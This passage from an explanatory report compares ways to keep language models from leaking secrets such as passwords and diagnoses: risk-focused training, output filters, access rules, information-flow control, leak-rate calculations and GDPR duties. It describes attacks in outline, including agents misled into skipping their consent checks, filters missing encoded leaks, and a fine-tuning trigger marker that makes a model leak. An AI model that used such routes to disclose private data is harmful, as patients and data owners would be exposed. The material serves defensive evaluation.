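Schwarzer and Niekum propose a third kind of training, meant to make a small test better at predicting how the model will behave on the worst prompts in deployment. They call its objective the *forecastability loss*.

At each step, training takes the 935 prompts for a password and splits them at random into a test of 44 and a simulated deployment of 891. It fits a line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extends it to forecast the highest leak probabilities in the deployment, as described earlier. The loss is the weighted sum of the squared errors,

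Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²,

where j = 1 is the riskiest deployment prompt, j = 2 the next, and so on, for every prompt rarer than the test could contain. In the password game, the errors are differences between logarithms of probabilities. The weights wⱼ make each tenfold increase in the size of the deployment count equally.

Training then adjusts the model to reduce this loss, but this could make the model less safe. Suppose the forecast is 1% and the riskiest deployment prompt leaks 50% of the time. Training could make the forecast more accurate by lowering the 50%, or by making the test prompts riskier until the forecast rose to 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore use a prompt's gradient, the direction in which training would push its score, only when following it would lower that prompt's risk. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's other behaviour.

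An earlier version of the training, which kept the same split throughout, shows why this restriction matters. Without it, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the restriction, the risk fell but the error rose to 6.36. A longer run that drew a new split at every step lowered both.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. The untrained model answered 15 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, which is the comparison for the last row here:

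| | Direct risk minimisation | Forecastability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared forecast error | Less than 6-fold | About 60-fold |
| Reduction in highest leak probability | About 40 orders of magnitude | About 40 orders of magnitude |
| Ordinary prompts answered normally, out of 16 | 0 to 9 | 14 to 16 |

The 60 is an average over ten training runs, and the median was 46. In more familiar terms, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 57 before training and about two afterward.

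Both methods lowered the worst-case risk equally, so the table gives no reason to prefer the forecastability loss for safety alone. Its advantages were a better forecast and a smaller drop in usefulness. The better forecast has limited practical value, because an operator would make the same decision whether the highest leak probability was 10^−41 or 10^−35.

Forecast accuracy matters more when a developer wants to change the model as little as possible. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a gentler version of the training for this purpose, using the stricter system prompt. It reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 4.4 and the highest leak probability by a factor of about 400 on average. Most of the worst prompts had almost always caused a leak before this training, so a typical one would still cause a leak about once in 400 replies. A few prompts became riskier, including 33 of the 935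 prompts for one password.

### How far the training results reach

The figure of 40 orders of magnitude applies only to one-token passwords that come first in the reply. The separate check of complete replies from a 4B model found no leaks after either kind of training, but it was only large enough to put the leak rate below about 3.7 in 10,000.

A more serious limitation is that Schwarzer and Niekum optimised the attack prompts against the model before training, so the results don't show what a new search against the trained model would find. Training also needs examples of the rare kinds of prompt it is meant to protect against. It worked when the test contained only mild prompts and the deployment contained other kinds, but the training prompts were split into the same two groups. A kind of prompt missing from both groups would have had no direct effect on the loss.

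In tests on larger models with the stricter system prompt, the squared forecast error fell by an average factor of at least 131 at each of four sizes up to eight billion parameters. In one of the three runs on the largest of these models, it fell by a factor of only six. There is no evidence yet from models of the size that companies usually deploy.

Training can produce excellent scores by breaking the model, as happened in an attempt on real users' prompts to stop replies that begin with an offensive word. The measured risk fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, depending on the model's size, but the three models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked no longer gave usable replies to any of 16 ordinary prompts. Most of the replies were strings of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour was computed on the wrong token, so it did not reflect the change. After the gentler training,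 replies to 79 of 80 ordinary prompts were normal. A developer should always read some ordinary replies before trusting a fall in the leak rate.

### Training a model to share only what a task needs

Lowering the probability of one fixed string works for a password, but whether a model should disclose a diagnosis depends on the recipient. The diagnosis may belong in a letter to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. *It Takes Two* trains models to make this distinction by *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from how it behaves when given extra guidance.

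The model first writes an explanation of why each fact should or shouldn't appear in a particular task. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one with the explanations for the facts to share and the other with those for the facts to withhold. The model trains on tasks without explanations and learns to match both teachers at every token. If the teachers are weighted equally, the target probability for each token is proportional to the square root of the product of the two teachers' probabilities.

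Suppose the next word must be either an appointment time or a diagnosis. The sharing teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, while the withholding teacher gives the time 0.99 and the diagnosis 0.01. The combined target gives the diagnosis a probability of about 0.09, which is lower than the sharing teacher's 0.5 but about nine times the withholding teacher's 0.01. The method balances usefulness against disclosure, so it doesn't push disclosure as low as possible.

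The training lowered average leakage on CIMemories, the benchmark in which an assistant remembers private facts through many tasks. After 48 tasks, less than 5% of facts had ever leaked, compared with about 26% for the same model without the training and 21% after reinforcement learning that rewarded complete, leak-free replies. If every fact were equally likely to leak in every task, 5% would correspond to about 0.1% per task, which is still 1,000 leaks per million opportunities.

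The gains were smaller on agent tasks unlike those in training. Across seven models, leak rates on these tasks were still between 21% and 47% after training, and one model leaked slightly more than before. On the tasks it had trained for, Qwen3-4B-Instruct left out unneeded facts 85% of the time, up from 58%, but included everything necessary 64% of the time, down from 66%. These tests used invented data and checked only final responses, with five samples per prompt on the main benchmark. They provide good evidence about average leak rates but almost none about rare full disclosures.

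### Output filters

An output filter checks each reply or tool call before it leaves the system. The simplest kind searches for the exact secret and blocks any output that contains it. This works for a long random password, whatever the prompt and however unlikely the reply. It also catches a refusal that quotes the password. But the filter has to read the complete output first. If the software displays words as the model writes them, most of the password could be on the screen before the filter finds a match.

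A filter that looks for exact matches misses encoded passwords, paraphrases and a "yes" to a correct guess. Suppose a model leaks a password in one of every 100,000 replies, and a tenth of those leaks are encoded while the rest are verbatim. The filter reduces the average rate to one in a million, but a prompt that gets the encoded password half the time will still get it half the time.

A filter can also confirm a guess at a secret with few possible values, such as a diagnosis, because it blocks only the correct value.

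A second language model can check replies for paraphrases of the secret, but its mistakes may coincide with the first model's. If the first model discloses a secret once in 10,000 replies and the checker independently misses one disclosure in 100, one reply in a million will disclose the secret undetected. If the same misleading context causes both failures, the rate could be as high as one in 10,000, the same as without a checker.

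*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this weakness in models that check themselves. It tested an agent with detailed instructions to verify who was asking and obtain the owner's consent before sharing private records. The attacks used to develop those instructions obtained only 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items. Three new attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6%, mainly by making a disclosure look like ordinary work, so that the agent never began the checks. A separate filter that reads the same conversation could fail in the same way, though this experiment doesn't show how often.

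Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, objects to output filtering for another reason, which is that the model has already read the secret by the time the filter runs. That is a problem if the model's provider shouldn't see the secret, or if the agent can send it out without going through the filter. If neither applies and the filter covers every output, a blocked disclosure hasn't harmed anyone.

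### Keeping the secret out of the model's context

Many secrets are credentials that a model can use without having them in its input. For example, a separate program can hold a database password. When the model sends a request for a customer's order, the program logs in, runs the query and returns only the result. The password never enters the model's input, so no prompt can make the model copy it from there. This removes both the average risk and the tail risk for that password, unless the program exposes it, perhaps in an error message or a file the model can open.

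The remaining risk is that someone who can't obtain the password might still persuade the agent to request every customer's records. The program therefore has to limit which queries it will run, ideally to those that return only data the current user could see without the agent. This makes the agent less flexible, because it can no longer run queries that the developer didn't anticipate.

### Checking authorisation before retrieval

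A model can't discuss a diagnosis without reading it, so the software has to decide when to supply it. Liu proposes a simple rule for assistants with a shared memory. Each stored fact carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The software adds the fact to the model's input only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list, or in symbols,

V ⊆ A,

where V is the set of current viewers and A is the fact's original audience.

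If the assistant's owner tells it a fact in a private chat with Bob, the assistant can use that fact in a later chat with Bob, but not once Alice joins. A fact from a chat with the owner, Bob and Alice remains available when only the owner and Bob are present. If the software can't tell who is present, it supplies only public information.

In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the model's input, and every permitted fact that a scenario called for was available. The rule that selects the facts is fixed logic with no random sampling, so the zero follows from the design, as Liu acknowledges, and the test mainly checks whether the software follows that design. The rule of three, which would allow a failure rate of up to almost 4%, therefore doesn't apply. The remaining dangers are mistakes such as a wrong list of participants, which could repeat every time, and keeping the secret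 would then depend on the model again.

The rule sometimes makes the assistant withhold facts from people who already know them. If Bob and Alice each heard the same fact in separate chats with the owner, the assistant can't mention it in a chat with all three. Liu accepts this drawback because the software would have to interpret the content to work out who knows what, and that would risk new leaks. Liu also makes no claim about an agent's actions, such as emailing a permitted fact to someone outside the conversation.

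### Following information after the model has read it

*Information-flow control* is for agents that must both read private records and write to outsiders. It labels private data, tracks what the agent does after reading it, and checks every route by which the data could leave. Shim and colleagues built one such system, FlowSeal.

Each private record is labelled with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. When the agent reads a record, the software marks the agent's working context as containing private data, and the label's restrictions apply to anything the agent writes afterwards. A program outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share. It lets through messages to approved recipients and stops those to blocked ones. For any other recipient, it sends the proposed text and the private records to a separate language model, which outputs only "safe" or "blocked". The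 agent can ask the owner for permission to share.

Ordinary code starts this check, so a misleading conversation can't persuade the agent to skip it. The separate model never sees that conversation. Shim and colleagues prove that no private information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly answers "safe". Their proof guarantees that the check takes place, but not that its answer is right. Hiding the conversation may also be a drawback, because a model that never sees the question can't tell what a bare "yes" confirms.

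Across three benchmarks and eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal held leakage to between 0% and 3.3% of private items. Under one of the new attacks, it cut leakage from 52.2% to 0.5%. In a smaller test with real email and document services, another attack obtained 34.7% of items from an agent that relied on a model-based privacy check, and none from an agent with FlowSeal. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative, a modest loss of usefulness. The leakage rates come from deliberate attacks and would probably be lower in ordinary use. But 3.3% is much too high to call disclosure rare, and the benchmarks were too small to measure a failure that occurs once in 100,000 attempts.

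### Whether training can be enough

Shim and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably protect a secret by its own judgement, because an attacker controls much of what it reads while deciding. Training doesn't remove this problem, and it can't easily provide a guarantee because nobody can check every prompt a user might write. Withholding a password provides a guarantee that holds for any prompt.

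The argument for training is that the probability of leaking a secret doesn't have to be exactly zero. If the reduction of 40 orders of magnitude in the password game held for every prompt, the remaining risk would be negligible. *It Takes Two* adds that removing forbidden facts doesn't teach a model how to use the permitted ones. A model trained in that paper to behave as if it had only the permitted facts leaked less, but it also left out more of what the task required.

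The experiments don't settle the matter, because neither side tested the other's best method. Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with five prompt-based defences, but not with a model trained to protect its secrets. Schwarzer and Niekum trained such models but didn't search for new attacks afterwards. A fair test would train a model, let attackers adapt to it, and compare the result with an untrained model behind FlowSeal. Until then, the claim that training can suffice is an extrapolation from small models and one-token passwords to prompts that nobody has tried.

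The stronger claim, that only withholding access can work, is true mainly of secrets the model never needs to read. A medical assistant has to read a patient's diagnosis to explain it to the patient, and may have to write to the patient's employer in the same task. Access rules can forbid sending the diagnosis to the employer, but it still takes judgement to decide whether a particular sentence reveals it. FlowSeal uses another language model to make that decision.

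## Deciding whether a model may hold sensitive data

An operator deciding whether a model may hold a secret first works out how low the leak rate must be, based on the harm from one full disclosure, the number of chances for it to happen, and the risk the operator will tolerate. The operator then checks whether any affordable test could show that the model's leak rate is that low.

### Listing the secrets

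Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to answer questions from patients and staff, and expects two million replies a year. The assistant might hold these secrets:

| Secret | Harm from one full disclosure | Can the hospital replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | Exposure of every record it opens | Yes, within minutes of noticing |
| Patient's phone number | Anything from nuisance calls to stalking | No, but the patient can change it |
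| Diagnosis | Distress, discrimination or blackmail | No |

An estimate of the harm from losing a password should include the harm from losing all the data it gives access to. A hospital can cancel a stolen password, but a thief could use it to copy thousands of diagnoses before anyone notices, and whoever has read a diagnosis will still know it years later. A password can therefore be as great a risk as a diagnosis, or greater, even though it can be replaced.

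Developers can keep the password from the model without calculating the risk of disclosure, because the assistant can work without seeing it. OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as secret or use it as a security control. The decision is harder for diagnoses, because the assistant has to read them to do its job.

### The hospital's calculation

The hospital decides to accept at most a 1% chance per year that the assistant fully discloses a diagnosis to the wrong person. That adds up to about 10% over ten years. If a supplier sold the same assistant to 100 hospitals and each accepted a 1% chance, the chance of at least one disclosure per year would be 63%. The supplier might therefore need a stricter limit than any one hospital.

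With two million replies, the average leak rate p has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^2,000,000 ≤ 0.01,

which gives p ≤ 0.000000005, or about 5 in a billion. By the rule of three, supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes about 600 million clean test replies. Other limits give these figures:

| Tolerated chance per year | Highest average leak rate | Clean test replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 in a billion | 6 billion |
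| 1% | 5 in a billion | 600 million |
| 10% | 53 in a billion | 57 million |
| 50% | 347 in a billion | 8.6 million |

To show that the chance of a disclosure in a year is at most 1%, the hospital would need a test about 300 times as large as a year's use. Even to show that the chance is at most 50%, it would need more than four years' worth of replies with no disclosures.

A less strict method keeps the 1% limit but drops the 95% confidence requirement, and treats every leak rate as equally likely before the test. After N clean replies, the chance of at least one leak in the next n is then n/(N + n + 1). For n = 2 million, lowering this chance to 1% still takes 198 million clean replies.

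A large developer could generate 600 million replies in a week at 1,000 a second. Finding that many realistic prompts and checking the replies would be harder. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean replies would leave about 600,000 for people to read.

The chance of at least one disclosure is never more than the number of replies times the average leak rate, however unevenly the leaks are spread over prompts. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, and a user who finds a dangerous prompt and keeps sending it would break that assumption. Forecasting the worst prompts from a smaller test doesn't solve the problem, since such forecasts have sometimes been wrong by a factor of thousands.

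Two million may also be too low, because an agent can disclose a diagnosis outside its final answer. If each reply also involved four queries, messages or saved notes that the wrong person could read, the agent would have ten million chances a year to disclose one. The limit would fall to about 1 in a billion, and the test would require three billion clean outputs.

### Adding a filter

Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of disclosures, whatever the prompt and whatever form the disclosure takes. The model could then leak in 5 of every million replies, or ten times a year, and only one leak in 1,000 would get through. About 600,000 clean replies from the model would be enough to support this higher rate, a thousandth of the original number.

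The hospital also has to test the filter. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses at most 0.1% of disclosures, the hospital would have to test it on about 3,000 disclosures and find that it catches them all. A test in which the model discloses nothing provides no examples, so a tester would have to write them or generate them with a version of the model that lacks the confidentiality instruction. Those disclosures may not take the same forms as the real model's rare ones.

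The thousandfold saving holds only if the filter catches the model's actual leaks as reliably as it catches the test disclosures. If the hospital tested the model and filter together and nothing got through in 600,000 replies, the result would support a combined rate of 5 in a million, not 5 in a billion.

There are good reasons to doubt that the model and the filter fail independently. If two patients have the same name and the software opens the wrong record, the model treats the other patient's diagnosis as the user's, and so does a filter that relies on the same record. A filter that searches for the names of illnesses could also miss a reply that doesn't name the illness but mentions a drug used only to treat it.

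The next table shows what happens if the filter never recognises some share of the leaks but stops 99.9% of the others. The middle column is for a model that leaks at a rate of 5 in a million.

| Leaks the filter never recognises | Chance of a disclosure per year | Clean model replies needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 600,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 6.5 million |
| 10% | 64% | 60 million |
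| All | Over 99.99% | 600 million |

Kinds of leak that the filter never catches make a disclosure about ten times as likely, even if they account for only 1% of leaks. The hospital therefore gains more from finding these kinds than from making the filter catch more of the leaks it can already detect.

### Reducing the loss or the number of chances

Restricting the assistant's access to data can reduce the risk more reliably than running a larger test. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that agents often have broader permissions than any one task requires. OWASP recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, and giving each agent only the access it needs.

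Suppose 95% of the hospital's replies go to patients, and the software gives the assistant only the record of the patient who is logged in. Unless the software opens the wrong record, those replies can't disclose anyone else's diagnosis. The other 5% go to staff, whose questions may involve several patients. That leaves 100,000 replies a year that could disclose another patient's diagnosis, instead of two million, and the test without a filter requires 30 million clean replies instead of 600 million.

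With a filter that stops about 98.9% of leaks, as in the 1% row of the table, the number of clean replies needed falls to about 330,000. The filter would also have to catch all of about 270 varied test disclosures. Each result has 95% confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Raising that to 95% takes about 400,000 clean replies and 335 caught disclosures.

A test of that size is feasible. If it finds no leaks on realistic staff questions, and the hospital has good reason to think the filter works as well on real leaks, the hospital could reasonably approve the assistant. If not, it should cut the assistant's access further, openly accept a higher risk, or keep diagnoses away from the assistant.

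Short-lived credentials reduce the loss from a disclosure but not its probability. A key that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a chat log the next day. But someone who receives it in a live conversation could copy 15,000 records before it expires, at 1,000 records a minute. A key that opens only one patient's record would prevent this, even if it lasted longer.

Expiry can't protect a diagnosis, because the hospital can't replace it with a new one. For secrets like this, the hospital has to reduce the chance of disclosure or the number of people whose information is at stake.

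Limits on repeated requests help when a prompt leaks a secret only occasionally. If a prompt leaks 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the secret, but a limit of five attempts cuts this to 4.9%. If the prompt leaks half the time, five attempts still succeed 97% of the time. Because users can pool their attempts, limiting requests about each patient also makes sense.

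Logging can shorten the time before the hospital cancels a leaked password or warns a patient, though it doesn't prevent the disclosure. The logs also provide further evidence about how often the assistant leaks. If the hospital checked a year's replies and found no disclosures, the upper bound on the assistant's leak rate would be about 1.5 in a million. Lowering that bound to 5 in a billion would take 300 years at the same pace, still with no disclosures. The log will contain diagnoses too, so it needs access limits at least as strict as the assistant's.

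### How the GDPR treats a single disclosure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets no permitted leak rate. It requires security measures appropriate to the likelihood and severity of the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art. A low measured leak rate could help the hospital argue that its measures were adequate, but the hospital would still have to deal with any disclosure.

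One accidental disclosure can be a *personal data breach* under the GDPR. The definition covers a breach of security that leads to the unauthorised disclosure of personal data, even by accident, and requires neither an attacker nor a minimum number of people affected. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that incidents can come from an organisation's own processing.

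The hospital's duties then depend on the risk to the people concerned:

| Likely effect of the breach | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|
| Risk unlikely | Record the breach internally |
| Risk | Record it and notify the regulator |
| High risk | Record it, notify the regulator and tell the people affected |

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the hospital to notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A later notice must include reasons for the delay. A company that processes the data for the hospital, such as the assistant's supplier, must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay.

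The 72 hours can start before the hospital has investigated. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone tells an organisation that they have accidentally received a customer's data, and provides evidence. The organisation is then clearly aware of the breach. A patient who sends the hospital a screenshot of another patient's diagnosis would probably start the 72 hours too.

Some disclosures don't require notification. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* (2025), a short guide for organisations, describes a case in which a faulty spreadsheet let an insurance agent see the details of about two dozen customers. The agent was bound by professional secrecy, reported the error at once and confirmed in writing that he had deleted the message. The data was not sensitive, so the insurer only had to record the breach.

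A diagnosis disclosed to a stranger is a very different case, even though it affects only one person. Health information is sensitive, and the hospital can't rely on a stranger to delete it or keep it private, so the hospital would probably have to notify the regulator, and often the patient too. This is an inference, because the guide's examples concern a stolen USB key, an email, ransomware and a hacked online service, not language models.

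A leaked password isn't necessarily a personal data breach in itself, but it becomes one if someone uses it to read patient records.

Regulators can impose a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for failing to make a required notification, and they can penalise inadequate security as a separate infringement. However, a breach doesn't by itself prove that the hospital broke the law.

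These rules may soon change. In October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced that it had agreed its position on simplifying them (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would require organisations to notify the regulator only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, and would give them 96 hours to do so. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The 72-hour rule therefore still applied as of late November 2026.

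### When to test again

A test that finds no leaks applies only to the system tested. A new model, new instructions, a new tool, further training, a different sampling temperature or a new group of users can change the leak rate. If the supplier updates the model every month, the hospital may need a new test every month, so it should ask for a fixed version that changes only with notice.

Fine-tuning needs particular care because it can damage a model's handling of private information even when the training data looks harmless. *Privacy Collapse*, published in January 2026, tested this on five OpenAI models and Llama-3-8B. The researchers created 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful replies. In one reply the assistant asked permission before looking through emails or files, and in the other it used whatever information it could reach. Neither version contained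 a privacy violation.

They then trained one copy of each model on each kind of reply and tested the copies on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which a model must judge whether to share personal details. Training on the replies that used information freely reduced the number of correct choices by an average of 70.2%, while training on the replies that asked permission reduced it by less than 1.5%. This suggests that the drop came from the models learning a general habit of using any available information, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

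Ordinary data caused smaller but still substantial drops in two of the models:

| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic conversations about emotional situations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

School maths problems caused no measurable drop. A hospital that fine-tuned its assistant on kind, attentive conversations with patients would be using data much like that in the first row.

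Standard tests probably would not have revealed the problem. After training on the sympathetic conversations or the customer support data, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge scores stayed the same or improved. Removing the 10% of sympathetic conversations that seemed most damaging to privacy reduced the drops to 14.9% and 11.1%, so screening the training data helps but doesn't replace a new privacy test.

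The researchers also trained models to use information freely only when a prompt began with a particular marker. These models leaked more when the marker was present but otherwise handled privacy normally. A model fine-tuned on data from an untrusted source could therefore pass a test of ordinary prompts and still leak sensitive data when a prompt begins with such a marker.

If harmless training can change a model's ordinary judgement this much, a leak rate of 5 in a million measured before fine-tuning is not good evidence of the rate afterwards. These results don't show how much fine-tuning changes the chance of a rare full disclosure, because PrivacyLens measures how often a model makes the right choice, not how often it reveals a protected secret. The models tested are also now old.

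The hospital can quickly screen each new version before the full test by rerunning the prompts that leaked or came closest to leaking. If the supplier provides token probabilities, the hospital can also compare the canary's probability with the earlier result. A large rise in that probability is enough reason to reject the new version. Even if the results don't change, the full test is still necessary, because the new version may leak on a prompt that was safe before.

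### What a test report should state

A test report should give the reader enough information to repeat the calculation for a different number of replies or a different tolerated risk. It should state:

- the date, the exact model version, and the instructions, tools, memory, filter and sampling settings;
- the secrets or canaries, the definition of full disclosure, and which outputs the tester searched and how;
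- where the prompts came from and how they differ from those expected in use;
- the number of prompts, the replies to each, and the full disclosures, with partial disclosures counted separately;
- the average leak rate, the any-of-k rate with its value of k, the highest leak rate for any prompt, and the 95% upper bound on the average;
- how often the system refused or failed to complete its task;
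- the error rates of any automatic judge, and the filter's results on known disclosures;
- the expected outputs per year, the tolerated chance of a disclosure, and the leak rate that these require;
- any assumption that different safeguards fail independently, with the evidence for it;
- which changes to the system would require a new test.
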